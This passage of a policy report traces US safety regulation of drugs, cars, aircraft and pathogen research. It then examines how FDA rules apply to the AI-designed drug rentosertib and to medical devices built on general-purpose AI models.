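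Many victims of a drug also never sue. People have heart attacks without taking any drug, so a patient may not suspect the pills, and some harms appear decades later. Doctors gave the hormone DES to pregnant women from the 1940s, and some of their daughters later developed a rare cancer. Many companies had made DES, and the daughters often could not find out whose product their mothers had taken. Courts normally hold a company liable only if the likelihood that it caused the harm is above 50%, so a company with 20% of the market would never be liable. Some courts responded by making each DES manufacturer pay according to its market share, but courts have rarely done this in other cases.

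Lawsuits are generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to review safe drugs as well as dangerous ones. But as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), lawsuits become expensive when the harm is hard to trace or there are a great many victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, while the rest goes mostly to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%.

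The main reason to check drugs before sale is therefore that some companies could not pay for the harm they cause and some victims would not sue. The United States uses both safety regulation and lawsuits, as Shavell's model suggests, but the two sometimes conflict. *A Unified System for Ensuring Drug Safety* (Cave, 2002) gives the example of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that lawsuits drove off the market although the FDA had concluded that it was safe. Juries have also found companies liable for inadequate warnings that the FDA had written word for word. Cave proposes that courts should punish companies that hide safety information from the FDA and otherwise accept its decisions. The Supreme Court has gone part of the way. In 2008 it held that FDA approval protects the makers of medical devices from many such lawsuits, but in 2009 it refused the same protection to the maker of a brand-name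 drug.

### The deaths that led to the laws

Shavell said that real laws match his theory only roughly, because interest groups and politics also shape them. In practice, Congress often acted after people had died.

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. It did not test for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports 105 deaths (71 adults and 34 children), while an FDA chronology gives 107.

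Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, so the FDA had to use the name of Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide as grounds to seize it. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this product had none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company with anything.

Lawsuits did follow. WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* quotes a report in Time magazine that by October 1938 the victims' families had collected more than $150,000, about $1,400 for each death. The harm was unusually easy to trace, and the company was able to pay at least that much. But Massengill had not known the drug was dangerous. A few simple animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the threat of a lawsuit had not made the company do either. Its owner said he felt no responsibility because there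 had been no error in manufacturing.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, required companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, as the FDA's *Part II* explains. The Act also brought medical devices under federal control and authorised factory inspections. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the Act shifted the FDA's work from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs to increasingly evaluating new ones.

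The next disaster happened mostly outside the United States. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness. By an estimate the FDA quotes, it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the company's safety evidence was too weak.

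The 1938 Act had therefore kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States, but it had not stopped the company from giving the drug to doctors while it was still in development. The company had already given it to 1,200 American doctors, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients took it, in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA links the drug to 17 babies born with deformities in the country.

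Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President John F. Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. Until then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. Now it had to wait for approval, prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, get informed consent from the people in its studies, and report serious side effects after sale.

Requiring proof that drugs worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver's campaign had begun with drug prices and misleading advertising, and the scandal gave him the votes for a broader law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had reduced the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half, though other economists thought part of the fall had other causes.

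The rules for cars were a response to the overall death toll rather than a single crash. By the mid-1960s, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and drivers got most of the blame. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers were selling cars whose design made crashes more likely and more deadly. Suing them was difficult. In *Evans v. General Motors*, decided in April 1966, a federal appeals court held that the company had no duty to design a car that protected people in a crash, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if its maker could foresee them. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, signed that September, let the government set safety standards for new cars. The first standards included requirements for seat belts and for steering columns that give way in a crash.

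For aircraft, the deaths came after the first safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History* traces aircraft certification to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Industry leaders had asked for that law because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential without federal safety standards.

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying in uncongested airspace under rules that relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. That August, the Federal Aviation Act created an independent agency responsible for civil aviation safety. The Grand Canyon collision mainly exposed a problem with air traffic control, so it better explains why the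 United States has a powerful aviation regulator than why that regulator checks aircraft designs.

### What the rules have in common

The American rules for all three products have similar parts, though each regulator has different powers:

| | Drugs | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | The condition named on the label | A type of road vehicle, such as a passenger car or a truck | A category of aircraft, with operating limits |
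| Responsible company | The holder of the approval | The manufacturer or importer | The holder of the design certificate |
| Evidence before sale | Trial results, which the FDA reviews | The maker's own certification that the car meets federal standards | Tests and analyses, which the FAA reviews or delegates |
| Reports after sale | Serious side effects | Defects, and claims of deaths and injuries | Certain failures, malfunctions and defects |
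| Ways to remove a danger | Withdrawing approval, seizing stock or requesting a recall | Ordering a recall and free repairs | Grounding aircraft or ordering repairs |

A drug's stated use determines what the company has to prove. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* says a company must show that a drug works "for the marketed indication", meaning the condition it will advertise the drug for. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other conditions, and often do. The FDA regulates the company's claims much more closely than it regulates how doctors prescribe.

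Unlike drugs and aircraft, cars do not need government approval before they are sold in the United States. The carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of them afterwards to check. In the European Union, a public authority has to approve each type of car. Self-certification suits requirements that anyone can measure, such as how much force a seat belt must withstand. It also means that a company can generally sell a new feature without permission if no standard covers it, and that the government has to find a defect before it can order a recall.

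A recall also requires finding the product. In 1937 the FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists onto the search for Elixir Sulfanilamide. They traced it through sales slips and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. If customers had been able to copy the medicine at home, as they can copy a model's weights, no number of inspectors could have recovered it all.

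### Rules that begin before the product exists

The rules for several kinds of product also cover some research and development, which LeCun treats as separate from products. Drug regulation covers trials and some laboratory work, and makers of medical devices and aircraft must follow rules during design.

For medical devices, these rules are known as design controls. The FDA introduced them in a 1996 regulation after finding that many faulty devices had been made exactly as designed, so inspecting the factory would not have helped. In its explanation of the regulation, the agency attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989 to design errors that better controls might have prevented. For failures involving software, the figure was over 90%.

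A company that develops an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, has to work through several steps:

1. It plans the work and decides who is responsible for each part.
2. It turns the needs of patients and nurses into requirements that it can test, such as how accurate the dose must be.
3. It produces the design, including drawings and software, and holds formal reviews as the work proceeds.
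4. It verifies that the design meets the requirements.
5. It validates the pump by checking that it suits its users under real or simulated conditions. A pump can meet every written requirement and still have buttons that a tired nurse will misread.
6. It transfers the design to production, and reviews any later change before making it.

The company keeps records of all this for FDA inspectors. Since February 2026 the FDA has based these duties on an international standard, ISO 13485, but the steps are much the same. Officials do not usually approve each step as it happens, but they can penalise a company for poor development work even if nobody has shown that its pump hurt anyone.

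The case for such rules is even stronger for aircraft software. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing one aircraft for that long would take about 114,000 years. Engineers cannot demonstrate this level of safety by flying the finished aircraft, so regulators also look at how carefully the engineers wrote the software.

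Companies that make aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the aviation body RTCA published in 2011. A company first works out what would happen if each piece of software failed, then assigns that piece one of five levels, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, Level D only 26 and Level E none. The objectives cover planning, requirements, coding, testing and the control of changes, and at the higher levels someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

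Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software deploys a brake when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must show that it doesn't deploy the brake when only one of those conditions is met. The FAA accepts other methods if a company can justify them, but most companies use DO-178C because regulators already know it.

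Development rules require a company to examine its work and keep records, but they can still fail if the company misjudges the danger at the start. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. American accident investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the system as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. FAA officials had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

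Aviation also complicates Andrew Ng's argument that inspectors should look at the blender and not at its motor. The FAA certifies engines and propellers separately from the aircraft, since a faulty engine can be dangerous in any aircraft. But it does so only for engines that a company wants to put into certified aircraft.

The same limit applies to design controls and DO-178C. Design controls begin when a company decides to develop a particular device. The FDA said in 1996 that they were not meant for developing concepts or studying feasibility. Similarly, a university team can invent a new way to steer an aircraft and test it in a simulator without meeting any DO-178C objectives. If a manufacturer later wants to use the team's code in an airliner, it has to supply the missing evidence or rewrite the software. These rules still influence earlier work, because a supplier that hopes to sell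 to aircraft makers has a reason to keep good records from the beginning, but they do not oblige anyone else to keep them.

LeCun is therefore right that strict rules for drugs, devices and aircraft can leave most research alone. But those rules do not support waiting for a finished product before regulating. Regulators look at development when they cannot judge a product's safety well enough from its finished form, or when people could be hurt before it is finished, as the American thalidomide patients were.

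### When research itself needs a licence

In a few fields, such as work on dangerous pathogens, the law regulates research even if nobody intends to make a product from it. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or anything else on a federal list of "select agents" must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The registration works like a licence. The laboratory must have plans for safety, security and emergencies, inspectors visit it, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents. Researchers need separate permission for certain experiments, such as making a listed bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

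Congress built up these rules in two stages. In 1995, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups bought plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory samples. The next year, Congress passed a law regulating transfers of such agents, but not possession. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register even to possess the agents.

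Shavell's conditions help explain why product rules would be too late here. The harm could be far greater than any laboratory could pay for and might be very hard to trace. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect in the anthrax case. The danger also begins in the laboratory, even when there is no product or customer. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox, which she had almost certainly caught from a laboratory on the floor below her workplace.

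The American rules are narrow. Most biologists never need to register, because the list leaves out the ordinary microbes they work with, and a laboratory can keep small amounts of some listed toxins without registering. Officials can enforce the rules because the agents are physical samples in laboratories they can visit. But licensing gives limited protection against someone who already has permission. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried.

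## How do drug rules deal with a medicine designed with AI?

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it. The pill's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. No regulator has approved it yet.

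### From a suggestion to a first dose

Most drugs work by blocking or activating a protein in the body, which researchers call the target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico used its software PandaOmics to look for a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The software combined biological data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It then ranked possible targets, using filters that favoured proteins that were new to the field and could plausibly be blocked by a small molecule. A protein called TNIK came first. Other researchers had linked TNIK to several processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

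A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early versions blocked TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. More rounds of design led to rentosertib, about 18 months after the team had started looking for a target.

Insilico did not need the FDA's permission for any of this. An American company can get the idea for a molecule from an AI model, a plant or a guess, and it does not have to submit any evidence to the agency at this stage because it is not giving the molecule to anyone.

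The evidence starts with laboratory and animal tests. Ren and colleagues gave rentosertib to mice whose lungs they had scarred with a chemical. Two weeks of treatment reduced the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at the two higher doses. The results were similar to those of nintedanib, a drug doctors already use for IPF. But before a trial in humans, the FDA is more interested in harm than in benefit. A company normally has to show which organs the drug damages in animals, and at what dose, so it can choose a much lower dose for the first volunteers.

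The main safety studies must follow rules called good laboratory practice. The laboratory needs a written plan, trained staff, a quality unit independent of the people running the study, and records that let an inspector reconstruct what happened. These rules govern how the laboratory does the study, so they apply in the same way whether or not the molecule was designed with AI.

The company then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which includes the animal results, the trial plan, and details of how the company makes the drug and what impurities are in it. The FDA needs to know exactly what the molecule is, but not how its inventor came up with it. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics committee must also approve the plan and volunteers must give informed consent. These rules closed the gap that had let thalidomide reach American patients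 before approval.

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, usually in a few dozen healthy people. Insilico first gave volunteers a single injection of 100 micrograms, too little to have much effect, to see how the body handled the drug. It then ran a phase 1 trial in New Zealand with 78 healthy volunteers. In one part, 40 people took a single dose or a placebo, with doses rising from 10 mg in the first group to 120 mg. In another, 24 people took the drug or a placebo every day for a week. Raising the dose in steps protects volunteers when predictions from animals are wrong, and would protect them just as well if an AI model's were. Ren and colleagues report that volunteers tolerated the drug, and that a separate trial in China gave similar results.

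### What the patient trials have found

In phase 2, researchers give the drug to people who have the disease, to find out whether it seems to work and at what dose. Insilico's published trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and lasted 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the placebo. The main purpose was still to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The figures come mostly from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), while GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* describes the effect of the two lower doses:

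| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20.3 ml | No meaningful improvement | No meaningful improvement | +98.4 ml |

The gain in the last column is encouraging because lung capacity normally falls in this disease, but it is very uncertain with so few patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. Based on a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the groups is about 119 ml, with a plausible range from just below zero to about 245 ml. Oddly, 30 mg twice a day did not help, even though those patients took the same total amount as the group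 that improved. The drug may have to reach a high peak in the blood, or the improvement may have been partly luck.

Serious adverse events were most common at the dose that seemed to work. Insilico Medicine called such events rare in its announcement, although 16 of the 71 patients had one. The disease presumably caused some of them, since three of the 16 patients were taking the placebo. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea, and Insilico says all adverse events went away after patients stopped. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, cautioned that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

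The record of AI-designed drugs doesn't justify skipping those studies. The trial's researchers noted that drugs discovered with AI had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, according to AJMC. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because they don't work well enough or do too much harm. AI can find candidates faster without making each one more likely to succeed.

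A second phase 2 trial, in the United States, started in February 2024. Insilico planned to enrol 60 patients but later reduced the target to 40, according to DecenTrialz's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983* lists the completion date as the end of February 2026 and the legal deadline for reporting results as February 2027.

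Phase 3 trials are larger and longer than earlier trials, and provide most of the evidence for approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The company plans to enrol 320 patients, who will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial has 47 centres, all in China, and its main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year.

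Bristol Myers Squibb has just finished a similar trial of another IPF drug, admilparant. It enrolled about 1,255 adults and also measured lung capacity over 52 weeks. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that patients on 60 mg twice a day did significantly better than those on placebo, but the result for 120 mg was not statistically significant. Both companies have to show an effect on patients' lungs over a year, and using AI doesn't get Insilico an easier test, though its trial is only about a quarter of the size.

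Even a clear success in China might not be enough for FDA approval. The FDA accepts foreign trials if it can verify the data and the results apply to American patients. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place entirely in China, and asked for a trial in several countries. According to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from Xu's hospital, PUMCH, the FDA granted rentosertib orphan drug status in February 2023. That status gives companies financial incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, but it doesn't lower the standard of evidence.

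### Approval, manufacturing and monitoring

To sell rentosertib in the United States, Insilico would have to send the FDA a new drug application with the results of all these studies, including unfavourable ones. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one such trial if other evidence confirms it. Its reviewers can repeat the company's analysis with data on individual patients, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials. The reviewers then decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the condition on the label, which for rentosertib would mean weighing any slowing of the disease against the risk to the liver. They would base their decision on what had happened to the patients, not on PandaOmics' high ranking of TNIK.

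The FDA also checks how the company makes the drug. Under current good manufacturing practice rules, a factory must control its ingredients and equipment, test every batch and investigate any that fails. A medicine can be badly made even if its molecule is well designed. In Massengill's elixir of 1937, for instance, the drug was useful but the solvent was poisonous.

Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose half of the 320 patients in Insilico's trial take rentosertib, and it causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing even one case would be only about 15%. The seller of an approved drug has to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them, and doctors and patients can also send reports. The agency can require new warnings or further studies, and can withdraw its approval.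 The seller has the same duties whatever tools it used to find the molecule.

### When AI produces the evidence

It doesn't matter whether AI designed a molecule, as long as the evidence about it doesn't come from AI too. But companies also use AI to produce the evidence. They use it to predict how a drug will behave in the body, process reports of side effects and reduce the number of animal tests. A mistake by one of these models could mislead the FDA.

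The agency addressed this problem in January 2025 in draft guidance for companies, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model's output:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which means the model's exact role, how the company will use its output, and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
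3. Assess the model risk, which is the chance that the output leads to a wrong decision and harms someone.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

Model risk depends on two ratings. The first is the model's influence, or how much the decision rests on its output compared with other evidence. The second is the consequence of a wrong decision. They work roughly like two numbers multiplied together, since raising either one raises the risk, but the FDA gives no formula and leaves the ratings to expert judgement. It illustrates them with two imaginary drugs:

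| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right amount of liquid? |
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence of the model | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
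| Model risk | High | Medium |

In earlier trials of Drug A, everyone stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although some participants turned out to be at low risk of a reaction. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, based only on a model's rating of their laboratory results and other characteristics recorded before the dose. If the model wrongly rates someone as low risk, that person could have the reaction at home, far from treatment.

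Even a good model would sometimes make this mistake. If 20 of 1,000 participants were going to have the reaction and the model identified 95% of them, it would still miss one, who would be sent home. Improving the model wouldn't make the reaction less dangerous, but the company can reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor assess everyone the model rates as low risk. The staff who measure samples of Drug B provide the same kind of check, which is why the FDA rates its risk as medium.

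The FDA expects more proof when the risk is higher. For a model like the one for Drug A, it may ask how the company chose and labelled the training data, how the company trained the model, and how accurate the model is on data not used in training, such as data from a different trial. If people will work alongside the model, the company should test how well they perform together. If the model falls short, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, retrain the model on more data, add safeguards, switch to a different kind of model or give up on that use. If a model stays in use, for instance in a factory, the company should also keep checking its performance, because new data may differ from the training data.

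These questions apply equally to open and closed models, but may be easier to answer for some models than for others. The FDA wants a company that builds on an existing model to say what data went into the original training. A closed model's developer may refuse to tell its customers, and many open-weight developers don't publish the information either, so this is easier to do with a model that is open source in the strict sense. A company that holds the weights can also keep using exactly the version it tested.

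The guidance does not cover AI used to discover drugs, so it does not apply to the use of PandaOmics and Chemistry42 to choose TNIK and design rentosertib. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, for example by helping to write an application, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the studies. The guidance would apply if Insilico used AI to decide which patients to monitor in its American trial.

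The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and companies can use another method that meets the legal requirements. In June 2026, almost a year and a half after publication, the FDA still listed it as a draft that was "not for implementation". The agency's drug centre had by then put AI on its list of planned guidance for the year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. But the FDA's power to reject weak evidence comes from the drug laws, so it does not depend on the guidance being finished.

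### Ten principles and a change of leadership

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, agreed on ten principles for using AI to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA published them as *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), and the EMA published the same principles. Several match the draft guidance. Companies should define a clear context of use, match their checks to the risk, test the whole system including the people who use it, and keep monitoring it. They should also document where their data came from, follow good practice in building models, comply with existing legal and technical standards, and involve experts in both AI and the medical problem. AI should respect ethical, human-centred values, and users and patients should get clear information about it in plain language.

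The principles are too general to settle a dispute about a particular model because they include no thresholds or required tests. The two agencies describe them as a foundation for more detailed standards. For now, the principles may be most useful for helping a company prepare for both regulators at once. Like the draft guidance, they cover evidence from animal studies onwards, not drug discovery.

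It is less clear who will write the detailed American rules. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the draft guidance, told Bilodeau, "It's unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are around FDA-wide efforts." In November the FDA (2026) said that one of its key priorities was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI.

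The FDA also uses AI in its own work. Under Makary it introduced Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and it later announced plans to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. The number of AI uses it reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. These tools could save reviewers a lot of time, but a reviewer who relies on a faulty summary could miss a warning sign in a company's data.

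### Is LeCun's example a good one?

Drug law protects patients from a bad drug by requiring evidence about the drug itself, which works equally well whether the designer used an open model, a closed model or no AI. Insilico found rentosertib with proprietary software, but it would have had to run the same trials if it had used a free model from Hugging Face. A licence for AI models used in drug discovery would add little protection for patients, because trials would still have to show whether each molecule was safe and effective.

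The example gives weaker support to LeCun's view that research and development should be free of regulation, because drug law also covers trials and animal safety studies. When a company uses an AI model to produce evidence, the FDA may even ask how the model was trained. But it asks because of how the company wants to use the model, and a researcher who trains the same model out of curiosity has no obligation to the FDA. This is consistent with LeCun's preference for regulating applications.

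The protection could weaken if AI replaces too much of the independent evidence. Since the end of 2022, American law has explicitly allowed companies to support a human trial with cell tests or computer models instead of animal tests, and the FDA and the EMA expect AI to reduce animal testing further. This could be good for patients as well as animals, because animals are often a poor guide to how humans will react. But a company might design a molecule with one model and predict its side effects with another that learned from the same toxicity data. If those data lack examples of a certain kind of liver damage, both models may miss it. The FDA's recommendation to test models on separate data helps only if the separate data include such cases. Phase 1 would probably still reveal a common problem, but only after it had affected some of the volunteers.

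Regulators also have a limited number of reviewers. Insilico says it chose 22 candidate drugs between 2021 and 2024, taking an average of 12 to 18 months for each, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. FDA officials have already seen more applications that use AI, according to RAPS's *DIA*, an account of an industry conference panel. The cost of trials will limit how many new candidates reach an application for approval. Companies also pay the FDA millions of dollars in fees for each of those applications, which helps it hire staff. If reviewers still fall behind at that stage, patients wait longer for new drugs, but no untested drug goes on sale.

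Too many requests to start human trials would be more dangerous, because a trial can go ahead if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Overworked reviewers might let through a trial that they would have stopped if they had read the application properly. Ethics committees would still have to approve each trial, but they have limited time too.

Finally, the system depends on companies that want to test or sell a medicine openly. They must bring their evidence to the FDA because they cannot lawfully reach American patients any other way. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is also illegal, but the FDA has to find the seller first. Someone who uses drug-discovery software to design a poison has no reason to seek the FDA's approval.

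## What happens when a medical device or vehicle contains a general-purpose model?

A medical device built on a general-purpose language model is much less uniform than an approved drug, every tablet of which should contain the molecule that the company tested. Doctors or patients can type anything into the device, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. Its manufacturer may have bought or downloaded the model from another company, which trained it to write emails and software as well as to discuss chest pain. If that company runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model after the FDA has authorised the device.

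### How US law handles AI in medical devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages, without review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most software that analyses medical scans. Class III includes devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers, and a manufacturer usually needs clinical trials to get one approved.

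Most Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, and its device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the time, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through 510(k).

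The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to the AI company IntuitionLabs. The FDA finds these devices by searching its public summaries for AI terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

Few AI medical devices have gone through the kind of trial that a drug needs. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. A search like this can miss unregistered studies, and software that measures a heart on a scan may need proof of accuracy more than proof that patients live longer.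 But the low numbers also reflect the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer mainly has to show that its device matches an older one.

Recalls suggest that some devices are authorised despite having faults. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

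A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally needs a new clearance. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain on new scans twice a year. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will test each one and why the device will stay safe. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new clearance. For example, a company that sells stroke-detection software could plan to release a retrained version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. The company could not use the plan to start detecting tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

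The FDA authorised the first such plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit power to do so. The plans don't let devices change indefinitely through a chain of predicates. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a competitor must compare its product with the predicate as it was before any planned changes, unless a later version has its own clearance.

Change plans work if the manufacturer knows what will change. It can describe how it will retrain its own model, but it can hardly describe how OpenAI or Anthropic will change a hosted model next year.

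### Waiting for the first generative device

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that includes a language model. These accounts appear to conflict. However, Innolitics says UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions, so officials may not count the product as a generative AI device.

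Some tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which brings extra help from the agency during development. A pilot programme also lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

But many companies stick to administrative tools that the FDA does not regulate. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive.

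### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency stressed that it was a discussion paper, not draft guidance, and left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

It proposes judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would be low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would be high risk, even though the device only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not lower the rating. A device that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself would rate higher than one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection.

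Since nobody can test every conversation, the FDA suggests assessing devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams and work under supervision without first meeting every possible patient. It calls this a competency-based approach. The first stage is benchmarking, or large-scale testing without patients, on whichever of ten abilities are relevant to the device:

| Area | What the tests would cover | An example of failure |
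|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | Forgetting to lower a dose for a patient with weak kidneys |
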